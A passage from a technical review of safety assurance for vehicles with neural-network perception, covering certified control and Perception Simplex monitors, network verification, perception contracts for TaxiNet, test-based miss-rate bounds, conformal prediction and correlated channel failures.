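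The camera version checks whether the main system has located the lane correctly. A lidar certificate for the wrong strip of road is useless, and the main system usually finds the lane with a neural network. The main system submits the camera image and its proposed lane lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses classical image processing to check that they match markings in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, this monitor caught several wrong lane lines but also rejected correct lines whose markings were faded or hidden behind other cars. Jackson and colleagues consider this certificate less trustworthy than the lidar one because lane markings are a social convention, not a physical barrier. They have not verified this monitor's code.

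*Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, is another extension, which handles moving obstacles. The main system groups the lidar points into objects and gives each object a velocity. The monitor checks that neighbouring points of an object lie close together and move alike, that no part of the view ahead is empty, and that points labelled as road lie at ground level. It then calculates a stopping distance for each object from the object's speed relative to the car. They tested this in four simulated traffic scenes. In one, a bicycle crossed the road, and the monitor detected when it was too close. The checks don't yet account for sensor noise. They can also fail when nothing is wrong if a surface lies almost edge-on to the lidar, because neighbouring readings on it then differ greatly in distance.

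### How Perception Simplex turns geometry into a speed limit

Bansal and colleagues focus on missed obstacles because these recur in the fatal crashes they surveyed. Their monitor uses Depth Clustering, a published lidar algorithm. They use the algorithm's formulas to derive a detectability model, which specifies the obstacles the algorithm is certain to find at each distance.

The algorithm works upwards through each vertical column of lidar points, starting with a point on the ground. For each point, it calculates the slope of the line from the point below it. This slope is 0° on level ground and 90° on a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm marks the point as part of an obstacle.

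Suppose two beams in a column hit a vertical obstacle. The line from the last ground point to the first point on the obstacle has some slope α, and the line between the two points on the obstacle has a slope of 90°. The slope changes first by α and then by 90° − α. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the 10° threshold. The algorithm therefore detects any vertical obstacle tall enough for two beams to hit. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it when α exceeds 10°.

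The question is now how tall an obstacle must be to catch the beams, which follows from the height of the lidar and the angles of its beams. The beams spread out with distance, so the required height grows. Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line that never lies below the exact requirement, which gives the simple form

y ≥ ax + b,

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b are constants for a given lidar and threshold. Further versions of the proof cover leaning obstacles, sloping ground, measuring noise and obstacles with a gap beneath them, such as a car body. For the 64-beam lidar on the cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company, the exact requirement stayed below 0.5 m out to 75 m in the cases they plotted.

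Someone then has to decide how tall the smallest relevant obstacle is. Solving the inequality for x gives the distance within which the algorithm is certain to find it, and the vehicle must be able to stop within that distance. For a deceleration d, a delay L and an available stopping distance D, the highest safe speed is

v = √((dL)² + 2dD) − dL.

Bansal and colleagues calculate the maximum safe speed for a simulated car that must detect the 0.75 m-high back of a saloon car. Assuming a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 s and a safety margin of 0.1 m, they get 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. This speed implies that the algorithm is certain to detect the obstacle only within about 21.2 m, including the safety margin, although the lidar has a range of 100 m.

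The table applies the same formula to other conditions, with the same lidar and obstacle. The shuttle's delay is its 0.5 s reaction time plus the 0.1 s between checks.

| Case | Distance available | Deceleration | Delay | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 21.1 m | 7.5 m/s² | 0.01 s | 17.7 m/s |
| Simulated car with measured delay | 21.1 m | 7.5 m/s² | 0.048 s | 17.4 m/s |
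| Shuttle, dry road | 21.1 m | 4 m/s² | 0.6 s | 10.8 m/s |
| Shuttle, wet road | 21.1 m | 2 m/s² | 0.6 s | 8.1 m/s |
| Shuttle, dry road, haze | 9.9 m | 4 m/s² | 0.6 s | 6.8 m/s |
| Shuttle, dry road, dense fog | 0.9 m | 4 m/s² | 0.6 s | 1.2 m/s |

The second row uses the longest computing times that Bansal and colleagues measured, which total almost five times the delay they assumed. This has little effect on the speed limit, but the measured times leave out the wait for sensor data. The last two rows use their rule of thumb that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The shuttle can drive at its usual 10 m/s on a dry road in clear air but has to slow down in every other case. This requires knowing the visibility and the road's grip, and Bansal and colleagues leave measuring visibility to other work.

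*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a later design for air taxis. The system continuously estimates the greatest deceleration the aircraft can achieve, instead of assuming a value, and recalculates the speed limit during the descent. The paper also simplifies the detectability model by requiring that every surface of an obstacle be at least twice the gap between beams in both width and height. With beams 1° apart, this means at least 0.7 m in each direction at a distance of 20 m.

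### What the proof covers and how the design performed

The detectability model describes only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. The complete algorithm then groups the points into objects and filters out noise to reduce false alarms. The filter could in principle remove a real obstacle, and the theorems do not rule this out. The theorems also apply to the algorithm's formulas, not to the program that runs on the car.

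The monitor compares the obstacles it finds with the detector's list and brakes only if an obstacle is missing from the list and the car could hit it. If the detector has reported an obstacle, the monitor leaves the decision to the planner. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. The monitor brakes while the deer is missing from the list and releases the brakes once the detector reports it, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving might cause a worse crash. The guarantee therefore covers missed obstacles but not bad decisions about reported ones.

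To test the algorithm on real data, Bansal and colleagues chose 16 clear-weather scenes at random from Waymo's published recordings. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 were far enough away for the main lidar and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected and 163 as possibly missed. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real object or out of place, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two parts. They concluded that the algorithm had missed none of the 7,565 obstacles.

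That result is encouraging but provides little evidence about rare failures. The count treats every video frame separately, so the 7,565 obstacles come from far fewer separate occasions when an obstacle was in the path. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves, and none of the scenes included fog or heavy rain.

In simulation, a monitored car approached a stationary vehicle that had been deleted from the detector's output, at starting speeds of 5 to 40 m/s and from distances of 10 to 100 m. Over 2,400 runs in three configurations, the results matched those of a car that braked fully from the start whenever the starting speed was below 17.71 m/s. Some runs below this speed ended in unavoidable collisions. For example, a car that starts 10 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s has no room to stop. Above the limit, the monitored car collided more often than the car that braked at once.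 These results support the speed formula for one type of encounter, a stationary vehicle straight ahead.

### Small objects, harmless objects and faulty readings

Thin and low obstacles are a problem for both designs. The lidar certificate rules out only objects that exceed both the width and height limits, so a tall, narrow pole can stand in a path the monitor accepts. Low objects are a bigger problem, because the main system can't move the lidar's rows closer together. If the beams are 2° apart vertically, the rows are about 0.65 m apart at 18.5 m, and a person lying on the road could fit between them. Perception Simplex needs a beam on the ground in front of the obstacle. On Waymo's cars, the lowest beam of the main lidar reaches the ground 6.7 m away, so anything nearer requires extra sensors.

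A large but harmless object, such as a paper bag, can block the same rays as a falling rock. The certificate has the same hole in both cases, so the vehicle stops. Perception Simplex can't distinguish them either, but it relies on the planner's decision, so the vehicle can drive over the bag if the detector has reported it.

Neither design protects against a lidar that reports wrong distances. The proof for Perception Simplex assumes that every beam that hits a solid surface within range returns a usable signal, which very dark, transparent or mirror-like surfaces can prevent. Certified control seems safer here because a missing reading leaves a gap in the certificate, but the monitor cannot require a reading everywhere. On an open road, beams aimed above the horizon return nothing, so such a rule would never let the vehicle drive. Guajardo and colleagues therefore have the certificate represent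 these areas as points at infinite distance. If the lidar data does not distinguish open sky from a surface that absorbs the pulse, the monitor can accept a dark obstacle as empty space under this exception.

Bansal and colleagues also assume that all messages arrive on time and that none get lost, and they refer to earlier work on how to achieve this. For the shuttle, each lost lidar scan adds 0.1 s of delay and 1 m of travel, so the designers must include the distance travelled during the longest tolerated interruption in the stopping distance.

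Certified control can also stop a vehicle on an empty road because the main system has produced a poor certificate. Jackson and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop when the software has failed, but concede that this is a problem where stopping is risky. Their monitor checks each certificate separately, so one sparse scan is enough to stop the vehicle. They suggest tolerating a gap if it does not persist in the following scans. This would reduce false alarms, but a real obstacle could go unnoticed for longer.

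### A railway checker that made a simulated train less safe

Between 2021 and 2024 the German research project KI-LOK applied certified control to trains. Its example is a self-driving locomotive that has to recognise signals in a shunting yard. In the final report, *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) explain that correct obstacle detection cannot be described mathematically. Their group at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf therefore built a formal model of the steering and braking decisions and relied on tests for the detector. They used the B method, which describes a system in logic and set theory and has long been used for railway software. With a model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach, they showed that the steering is safe if the detector makes no mistakes.

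A runtime checker tests each sign the detector reports. The signs for "stop" and "proceed" both have two semicircles and differ mainly in the angle of those semicircles. The detector gives the checker the image and the sign's type and position. The checker crops the image to that position, finds outlines with classical image processing, and accepts the sign if two outlines have similar areas and the expected angle.

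Roßbach and Leuschel (2025), in *Certified control for train sign classification*, tested this on 45,472 artificial images with 74,935 signs, using three sizes of the same neural network. The checker reduced the number of wrong detections from between 3,044 and 17,440 per network to at most one. It also rejected between 9% and 19% of the correct detections. For the smallest network, the raw counts show that the share of all signs the system correctly recognised fell from 54% to 44%. Roßbach and Leuschel report 71% and 66%, which do not follow from those counts. They have not yet formally verified the checker, and the image processing library it uses is also unverified.

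A lost detection is harmless only if the train then stops. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, examined this by connecting the real detector and the checker to the formal model. They also added a safety shield, a rule in the model that uses a map of the signals. The shield ignores signals reported where none should be, and stops the train if the detector reports nothing at a known signal. They simulated 500 journeys for each setup:

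| Setup | Journeys without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker only | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Shield only | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Shield, with checker for "proceed" signs only | 80.4% | 247.0 |
| Shield, with checker for all signs | 63.0% | 216.8 |

With the detector alone, no journey was dangerous, because the detector kept reporting stop signals that weren't there and the train never reached the first real one. The shield let the train move, but about one journey in six became dangerous. Adding the checker for all signs removed every false detection but raised the share of dangerous journeys to more than one in three.

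Gruteser and colleagues traced the cause in the recorded journeys. The detector correctly recognised a "proceed" signal, which satisfied the shield. When the signal changed to "stop", the detector recognised the change, but the checker wrongly rejected it and the train continued past the signal. This checker could also take away a reason to stop, whereas a rejected certificate in the lidar design by Jackson and colleagues always takes away permission to drive. Exempting stop signs from the check brought the share of safe journeys back to 80.4%. The shield alone achieved 82.8%, and with 500 journeys per setup, the difference is too small to show whether the checker helps or harms.

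These percentages come from a simulation that picked images at random from videos to match the train's position and used a detector that was far from perfect, so they are not estimates for a real railway. Gruteser and colleagues attribute the remaining danger partly to signals that the detector misses, which never reach a monitor that checks reported signs.

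## What proofs and tests can show about the detector

No monitor can compensate for all of the detector's misses, so the safety case also needs evidence about the detector. Engineers can try to prove properties of the network, work out how accurate it must be for the rest of the system to stay safe, or measure how often it fails.

### Proofs about the network

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern local robustness. Take one image x, for which the network gives the output N(x), and set a limit ε on how far each pixel value may change. The network is locally robust at x if

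N(x′) = N(x) for every image x′ whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in x.

For a network that outputs a number, such as a distance, the equation becomes a limit on how far the output may move.

Suppose the shuttle's camera has one million colour pixels, each with three values from 0 to 255. It photographs a person in the lane, and the detector reports them. If a tool proves robustness for ε = 2, the detector also reports the person in every image whose values each differ from the original by at most 2. There are 5^3,000,000 such images, too many to test. The proof rules out failures caused by slight sensor noise and by deliberate changes too small for a human to notice.

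The proof still covers almost none of the possible images. If the person takes one step to the side, the pixels along the edge of their coat change by far more than 2 and the proof no longer applies. It also doesn't apply at dusk or to anyone else. A robustness proof shows that the detector's output stays the same across neighbouring images, not that the output is correct. If the detector misses the person in the original image, the proof guarantees that it misses them in all the neighbouring images too.

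Network size also limits these methods. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues wrote in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) that the methods worked only for modest-sized networks, and that nobody knew how to turn the results into strong guarantees about a whole vehicle. Watson, Alur and colleagues described the same size limit in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), and Bansal and colleagues came to the same view in 2026. The difficulty also depends on ε and on how the network is built, so the limit can't be given as a single number of neurons.

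Even a small network can be unsuitable for an off-the-shelf robustness check. TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway, has 24 layers, and the last three before the output have only 100, 50 and 10 neurons. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, could not apply such a check to it. They explain that TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of classes and contains a less common type of neuron, and that they had no access to its training data.

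A fast enough robustness check could also run during operation, on each new image. In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu suggests this as a defence against deliberately altered images. It would extend checking to scenes that nobody has photographed before. But it would test only whether the output is stable, so a detector would pass if it wrongly reported an empty road for the image and every slightly altered copy.

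*SAVER* (2024) describes a toolbox that samples disturbances instead of using proof. One of its examples adds random noise to TaxiNet's camera images. The aircraft starts 5 m from the centre line, pointing 10° away from it, and after 100 m it should be within 1 m of the line with a probability of at least 90%. The method needs 381 samples to estimate such a probability to within 0.1 with 99.9% confidence, from the formula n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2d²) with β = 0.001 and d = 0.1. The formula does not depend on the size of the network, so the method works for any detector. But an estimate to within 0.001 would take 3.8 million samples, and the result would still hold only for this stretch of runway and this type of noise.

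### Perception contracts

A perception contract starts from how wrong the detector may be before the rest of the system becomes unsafe. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, describe such contracts as bounds on perception accuracy that are sufficient to verify the whole loop of sensing, control and motion. For the shuttle, the contract is the premise r ≤ g + e, where r is the reported gap, g is the real gap and e is the permitted error. The team has to show that the detector satisfies it.

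This contract is stricter than safety requires. The reported gap only has to fall below 18.5 m, the distance at which the monitor must order braking, no later than the real gap does. If a person is 60 m away, the shuttle drives on whether the detector reports 50 m or 100 m.

The assumption-generation method by Păsăreanu and colleagues finds such a minimal condition automatically. They call it the weakest assumption, because the system is safe with a given network exactly when the network's outputs satisfy it. Their example is TaxiNet, a network that takes a picture of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller uses these two estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35° of its direction.

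To make the analysis finite, the researchers divide the aircraft's position into left, centre and right, where the centre extends 2.7 m to either side. They divide the heading in the same way, counting anything up to about 11.7° as straight, so TaxiNet can give nine reports. They first check the controller with perfect perception and find no errors. Next they allow the network to give any of the nine reports in any situation. The algorithm marks every situation in which the aircraft breaks a limit, then works backwards to find the reports that lead there.

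When the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading further right, six of the nine possible reports lead to an error. The three safe ones are "right, heading right", "right, heading straight" and "centre, heading right". Two of these are false, but all three make the controller turn left, which is correct. The condition therefore allows mistakes that do no harm. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses such conditions to work out requirements for the network.

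### Turning the condition into a runtime check

The aircraft's true position isn't available during operation to check whether a report is allowed, so Păsăreanu and colleagues derive a second condition that depends only on the sequence of reports, and use it as a monitor. The monitor has seven states when there are nine possible reports, and 301 states when a finer division gives 303. The tool takes 82 seconds to compute the larger monitor, which is still much smaller than the model of the controller and the aircraft's motion, with 92,709 states at the same resolution.

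A monitor can judge reports without being given the true position because, in the model, every command moves the aircraft in exactly one way. The reports determine the commands, and the commands determine where the aircraft goes from its known starting point. The monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. In effect, the monitor tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning, calculating its position from the commands given so far.

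The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the model describes the aircraft's motion. If TaxiNet always reports "centre, heading straight", the monitor never raises an alarm, because in the model an aircraft that starts on the centreline and steers straight stays on it. A real aircraft can drift in a crosswind and leave the taxiway even though every report passes the monitor's check.

The shuttle can't use this approach for obstacles, because its own movements don't determine where people stand. A monitor that receives only the detector's reports must allow for a person at any distance, so it could accept only sequences of reports that keep the shuttle stationary. The contract is still useful because it defines a miss for testing. The detector misses an obstacle if the reported gap is still above 18.5 m when the real gap has fallen below it.

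A drawback of the runtime check is that it stops the aircraft on the taxiway whenever a report would lead to an unsafe command. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate that the probability of at least one stop approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, although it rises much more slowly with a more accurate network. The monitored system's usefulness therefore depends on the network's error rate, which has to be measured.

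### From measured errors to the risk of leaving the taxiway

The closed-loop analysis by Păsăreanu and colleagues starts from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network reports each result for each true state. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the true position and heading. For the heading, the counts give these shares:

| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
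|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

TaxiNet reported the correct heading for 70.0% of the images. This analysis divides position into five ranges, and TaxiNet reported the correct range for 62.4% of the images.

The researchers then replace the camera and the network with these percentages, which gives a model called a Markov chain. At each step, the model draws a random report using the percentages for the true state, the controller turns the report into a command, and the command moves the aircraft to its next state. PRISM, a program that analyses such models, adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end with the aircraft off the taxiway.

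An aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight, has a risk of about 0.9% of leaving the taxiway within three steps, the fewest in which it can happen. This can be calculated by hand from the published model. At the first step, the controller gives the correct command 61% of the time, turns the aircraft right without need 27% of the time and turns it left 12% of the time. After a wrong right turn, the probability that the controller steers straight ahead instead of correcting the course is 20% at the next step and 17% at the one after that. If it makes both errors, the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The probability of this sequence is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091. Leaving on the left adds less than 0.0001, because TaxiNet recognises a left heading much better.

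Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects images on which the network will probably be wrong. It applies rules, learned from other images, to the values of the network's internal neurons. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed. On these, the network got 76.0% of headings and 65.8% of positions right, up from 70.0% and 62.4% without the guard. These gains are modest, but repeating the hand calculation with the new percentages gives a risk of about 0.4%, less than half the earlier figure.

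If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another one, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The model assumes each image is an independent draw, so the probability of ten rejections is 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. But the ten images come from the same camera within a short time, and low sun or a dirty lens would probably spoil all of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues state the assumption that the test images are independent samples from a fixed distribution.

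The same assumption affects the risk of leaving the taxiway. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found that TaxiNet can mistake other runway markings for the centre line, causing the system to fail. While those markings are in view, the error is likely to recur in each image, so the next report doesn't correct the wrong turn. A Markov chain that draws a new error at every step will underestimate the risk at such places. But on some runways a similar scene causes no failure at night, because the lights along the centre line let TaxiNet locate it.

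### What changes with the light and the place

Watson and colleagues repeated the TaxiNet analysis with separate data for bright and dark images. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight in the dark images, TaxiNet reported "centred but turned" 621 times and the correct position and heading 499 times.

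They then calculated the highest probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line over two stretches of 20 steps each. It starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%.

| Lighting | Highest error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

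The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and just over half the true figure for darkness. It would be correct only if the light changed at random at each step, in the same proportions as in the data set. Watson and colleagues found that the route has a similar effect. In their model of a small racing car with lidar, the error probability over four track segments was at most 6.9% if all four were right turns, but up to 33.8% if all were left turns.

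An operator rarely knows in advance what order the conditions will come in, so Watson and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any order. They assume that every stretch, whatever its conditions, has an error probability of at most ε, and that an aircraft that starts a stretch within certain limits also ends it within them. The error probability over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. If ε is 1%, the bound reaches 63% after 100 stretches. Such bounds quickly become useless for long journeys unless the network is very accurate.

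The same difficulty arises in new environments. Peper and colleagues replace each measured percentage with a range that allows for limited data, for example 66% to 69% instead of 67.5%, and calculate the risk for the worst values within the ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that its true percentages lie inside the ranges. For example, that probability might be 80%, and if the percentages do lie inside the ranges, at least 99% of journeys are safe. Nothing is known about safety if they don't, so the guaranteed figure for the new environment is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%.

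The method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones in experiments on an artificial navigation task and a standard exercise in which a small simulated car has to gain momentum to climb a hill. For a shuttle, it would require recordings from every new site, with the true positions of the obstacles marked.

### Combining proofs with tests in ScenicProver

Testing a whole vehicle wastes effort on conditions that a proof could cover. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, simulated tests and stated assumptions in one calculation. Its main example is a car with automatic emergency braking. The car measures the distance to the vehicle in front with a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned component, and uses the median of the three values.

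The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the radar and laser values are within the permitted error. The middle of the three values is then also within the permitted error, however wrong the camera is, because a value outside the permitted range is either above both accurate values or below both, so it can't be the middle one. Vin and colleagues proved this in the theorem prover Lean 4. The proof covers 35% of their simulated situations, so they could spend all their testing time on the remaining 65%.

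After eight hours of simulation, the combined method guaranteed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its minimum distance in at least 94.59% of situations. Testing the car as a whole for the same time guaranteed 91.55% at the same confidence, which the combined method passed within 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall, the combined method gave 99.81% and testing the whole system gave 99.61%.

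If the distance measurement is accurate with a probability of at least p₁ and the brakes work with a probability of at least p₂, both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, even if brake and sensor failures are related. Vin and colleagues assumed a probability of 99% for the brakes, so their combined lower bound could not have exceeded 99% however long they tested.

The example shows how the method works but offers little evidence about real detectors. It simulates the camera by adding a small random error to the true distance, without using a neural network. Vin and colleagues also state that their guarantee holds for the simulated system, and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. A result of 94.59% still allows a violation in one situation out of 18. The approach would suit the shuttle, though. A team could use proofs about the lidar for clear weather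 and large obstacles, and concentrate its tests on snow, low obstacles and other cases the proofs don't cover.

### Counting encounters without a miss

A team can also measure the detector's miss rate directly. Suppose the detector misses a share m of all obstacles. The probability that it misses none in n independent encounters is

(1 − m)^n ≈ e^(−mn).

If the detector has a true miss rate of m and misses are independent, the probability of no misses in n encounters is (1 − m)^n, which is close to e^(−mn) when m is small. This probability falls to 5% when mn = ln 20, or about 3. If the true miss rate were above 3/n, a record without a miss would have less than a 5% chance of occurring, so after n encounters without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n.

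The shuttle meets one obstacle in its path every 10 hours, so the test record translates into driving time as follows:

| Encounters without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Driving time needed | Missed obstacles per hour that the record allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3,000 hours | 10⁻³ |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 hours | 10⁻⁴ |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 30 million hours | 10⁻⁷ |

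At a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, a fleet of 100 shuttles that each drive 10 hours a day would miss an obstacle every 10 days. The same fleet would need 82 years to collect the evidence in the last row. These figures are for the detector alone. How much the monitor reduces the rate of missed obstacles depends on whether the two fail together.

The factor of 3 applies only to a perfect record at 95% confidence. With one miss it rises to about 4.7, and with two to 6.3. A team that wants to support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and expects one miss should plan for about 4,700 encounters. At 99.9% confidence, the factor is 6.9 even for a perfect record. ScenicProver uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact formula that covers all these cases. It fixes the number of tests before it starts, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good can no longer rely on the stated confidence.

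The same reasoning applies to the zero in the TaxiNet table. The detector reported "right" for none of the 2,101 images with a left heading. Even if those images are independent, the true share could be as high as 3/2,101, about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system but mostly left out the errors they had never observed, because including them made the calculation too slow.

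### Why 300 frames of one pedestrian are one encounter

A camera that takes ten frames a second records 300 frames of a pedestrian in half a minute. If the detector finds the pedestrian in all of them, a team might calculate an upper bound on the miss rate of 3/300, or 1%. But the formula requires independent trials, and these frames show the same person in the same coat, against the same background and in the same light, so a detector that finds the pedestrian in one frame will probably find them in the next. The 300 frames amount to about one trial, and one trial without a miss gives an upper bound of 95%, which provides almost no information about the miss rate.

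The miss rate per frame also doesn't show how long the detector loses each pedestrian. A detector with a 1% miss rate may lose each pedestrian for a single frame now and then, during which the shuttle travels 1 m. At the same rate, it may instead find 99 of 100 pedestrians in every frame and never find the other, whom the shuttle then hits.

The upper bound from the lidar test on Waymo's recordings depends heavily on what counts as an independent trial. It is 0.04% if each of the 7,565 obstacles is a trial and 17% if each of the 16 scenes is. The appropriate figure lies between the two, since one scene can contain several unrelated obstacles.

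### Why the sample must match operation

The 3/n bound applies only to the kind of encounters the team tested. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses one obstacle in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night. A test with 3,000 daytime encounters has a 74% chance of ending without a miss, in which case the team would report a bound of 1 in 1,000. That bound is correct for daytime encounters, but in winter, when half of the encounters happen at night, the detector would miss about 5 obstacles in 1,000.

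A team can avoid this by sampling from normal operation, so that night, rain and school traffic appear as often as they will in service. This gives a valid average, but rare conditions contribute few encounters. If 1% of the encounters involve snow, 3,000 encounters include 30 in snow, and the bound for snow is about 10%. To support a bound of 1 in 1,000 for each of 20 combinations of weather and light, the team would need 60,000 encounters, or 600,000 hours of ordinary driving.

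Staged encounters are faster to collect. The team can gather 3,000 in weeks by putting dummies and parked vehicles on a closed track. It then needs evidence that the detector finds dummies about as well as it finds people. For rare events, Pasareanu suggests sampling each group of conditions separately. She accepts that an unrepresentative data set supports only an average-case analysis, and argues that a system should be safe at least in the average case. She also proposes runtime checks that flag images unlike the test data.

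Narrow operating conditions make the detector easier to test. Tests for a shuttle that runs on one campus road, by day and in dry weather, need to cover far fewer kinds of encounter than tests for a car that may go anywhere. The team can also check more easily that the test sample resembles the conditions the shuttle will meet in service.

### Why retraining resets the count

A retrained network may miss obstacles that the old one found. Vin and colleagues point out that even small changes, such as those from fine-tuning, can invalidate all earlier analysis of a system treated as one piece. A team that has divided the system into components with separate contracts can keep its evidence about the brakes and the monitor, but it has to retest the detector.

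Recordings make it less work to test a new network, because the team can run it on the old images. But the test is useful only if those images played no part in the network's training. If the detector misses a cyclist and the team adds that cyclist to the training data, success on the same recording shows only that the detector has learned this example.

Using the same recordings to choose a network and to test it weakens the evidence. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a network, each with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000, on the same 3,000 encounters. Each version has a 5% chance of missing nothing. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one version misses nothing is 64%. The team then selects that version and reports a bound on its miss rate that holds only for a network chosen before the test. Testing the selected version on new encounters, collected after the choice,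 would solve the problem.

### What conformal prediction adds

The 3/n bound concerns how often the detector fails, but a perception contract needs a limit e on the size of the detector's error. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can supply such a limit from data. The team collects, for instance, 999 encounters not used for training. For each one, it records how far the reported gap exceeded the real gap when braking should begin. It then sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 990th, which might be 0.8 m.

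If the next encounter comes from the same source as the others, its error will be at most 0.8 m with a probability of at least 99%, because it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The method can be used without knowing the network's internals or assuming anything about how the errors are distributed. Adding this 0.8 m would raise the shuttle's braking threshold from 18.5 m to 19.3 m.

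For a network that chooses between classes, the method produces a set of possible classes. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies it to a taxiing network that distinguishes 15 states (five positions with three headings each). The network gives each state a probability, and the conformal procedure uses these probabilities to build a set that contains the true state with the chosen probability. A safety rule can then require a command that is safe for every state in the set. In poor light the set will usually be larger, so the aircraft will move more cautiously. The study takes its training and calibration images from one data set, which is sound only if no image is used for both.

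The central assumption is that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Successive video frames violate this assumption, and so does a change of season or route. The guarantee also applies to only one prediction at a time. If an aircraft makes 20 predictions, each guaranteed to be correct with 99% probability, the guaranteed probability that all 20 are correct is only 80%.

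The 99% is an average over all conditions. If one encounter in ten happens at night, it can mean 100% by day and 90% at night. The team can calibrate separately for night, but it then needs enough night encounters.

The main weakness is that the contract can exclude rare missed obstacles. Suppose that in three of the 999 calibration encounters the detector missed a person and reported a van 60 m behind them. These three 60 m errors are the largest in the ranking. The 990th error is still 0.8 m, so the contract looks as good as before, but the three people fall in the 1% that it excludes. If the team asks for 99.7% instead, the limit rises to 60 m, and the shuttle has to brake for anything the detector reports within 78.5 m.

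## Calculating the risk of the two together

Tests give the team a miss rate for the detector, and a proof makes a fault in the monitor unlikely. The safety case must combine the two into one figure for how often the shuttle does something dangerous that the monitor fails to stop. If the monitor is simple enough to be free of faults, the team can calculate this figure by multiplication, but multiplying the detector's failure rate by the monitor's gives the wrong answer.

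### Why multiplying two failure rates goes wrong

Suppose two separately developed detectors each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters. Now suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, where each detector misses 10% of obstacles, and neither misses any in clear air. Each detector's overall miss rate is still 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If their misses are independent within fog, both miss the same obstacle there with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so they fail together in 1 of every 10,000 encounters overall. That is 100 times the rate calculated by multiplying their overall miss rates.

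Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula for two fallible channels, A and B:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB).

Here θA and θB are the channels' failure probabilities for each kind of encounter. Their covariance is positive if the same encounters are hard for both, as in the fog. It would be negative if one channel failed mainly in fog and the other mainly in the dark. Assessors rarely know the covariance, and they cannot assume it is zero, as experiments with separately written programs have shown.

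Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, describe a two-channel system whose developers argued that multiplying the channels' claimed failure rates could not understate the risk, because both claimed rates were much higher than the true ones. Zhao and colleagues object that nobody can tell whether this caution outweighs the dependence between the channels. In the fog example, developers would have to overstate both miss rates tenfold just for the product to reach the true figure.

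### A channel that may be perfect

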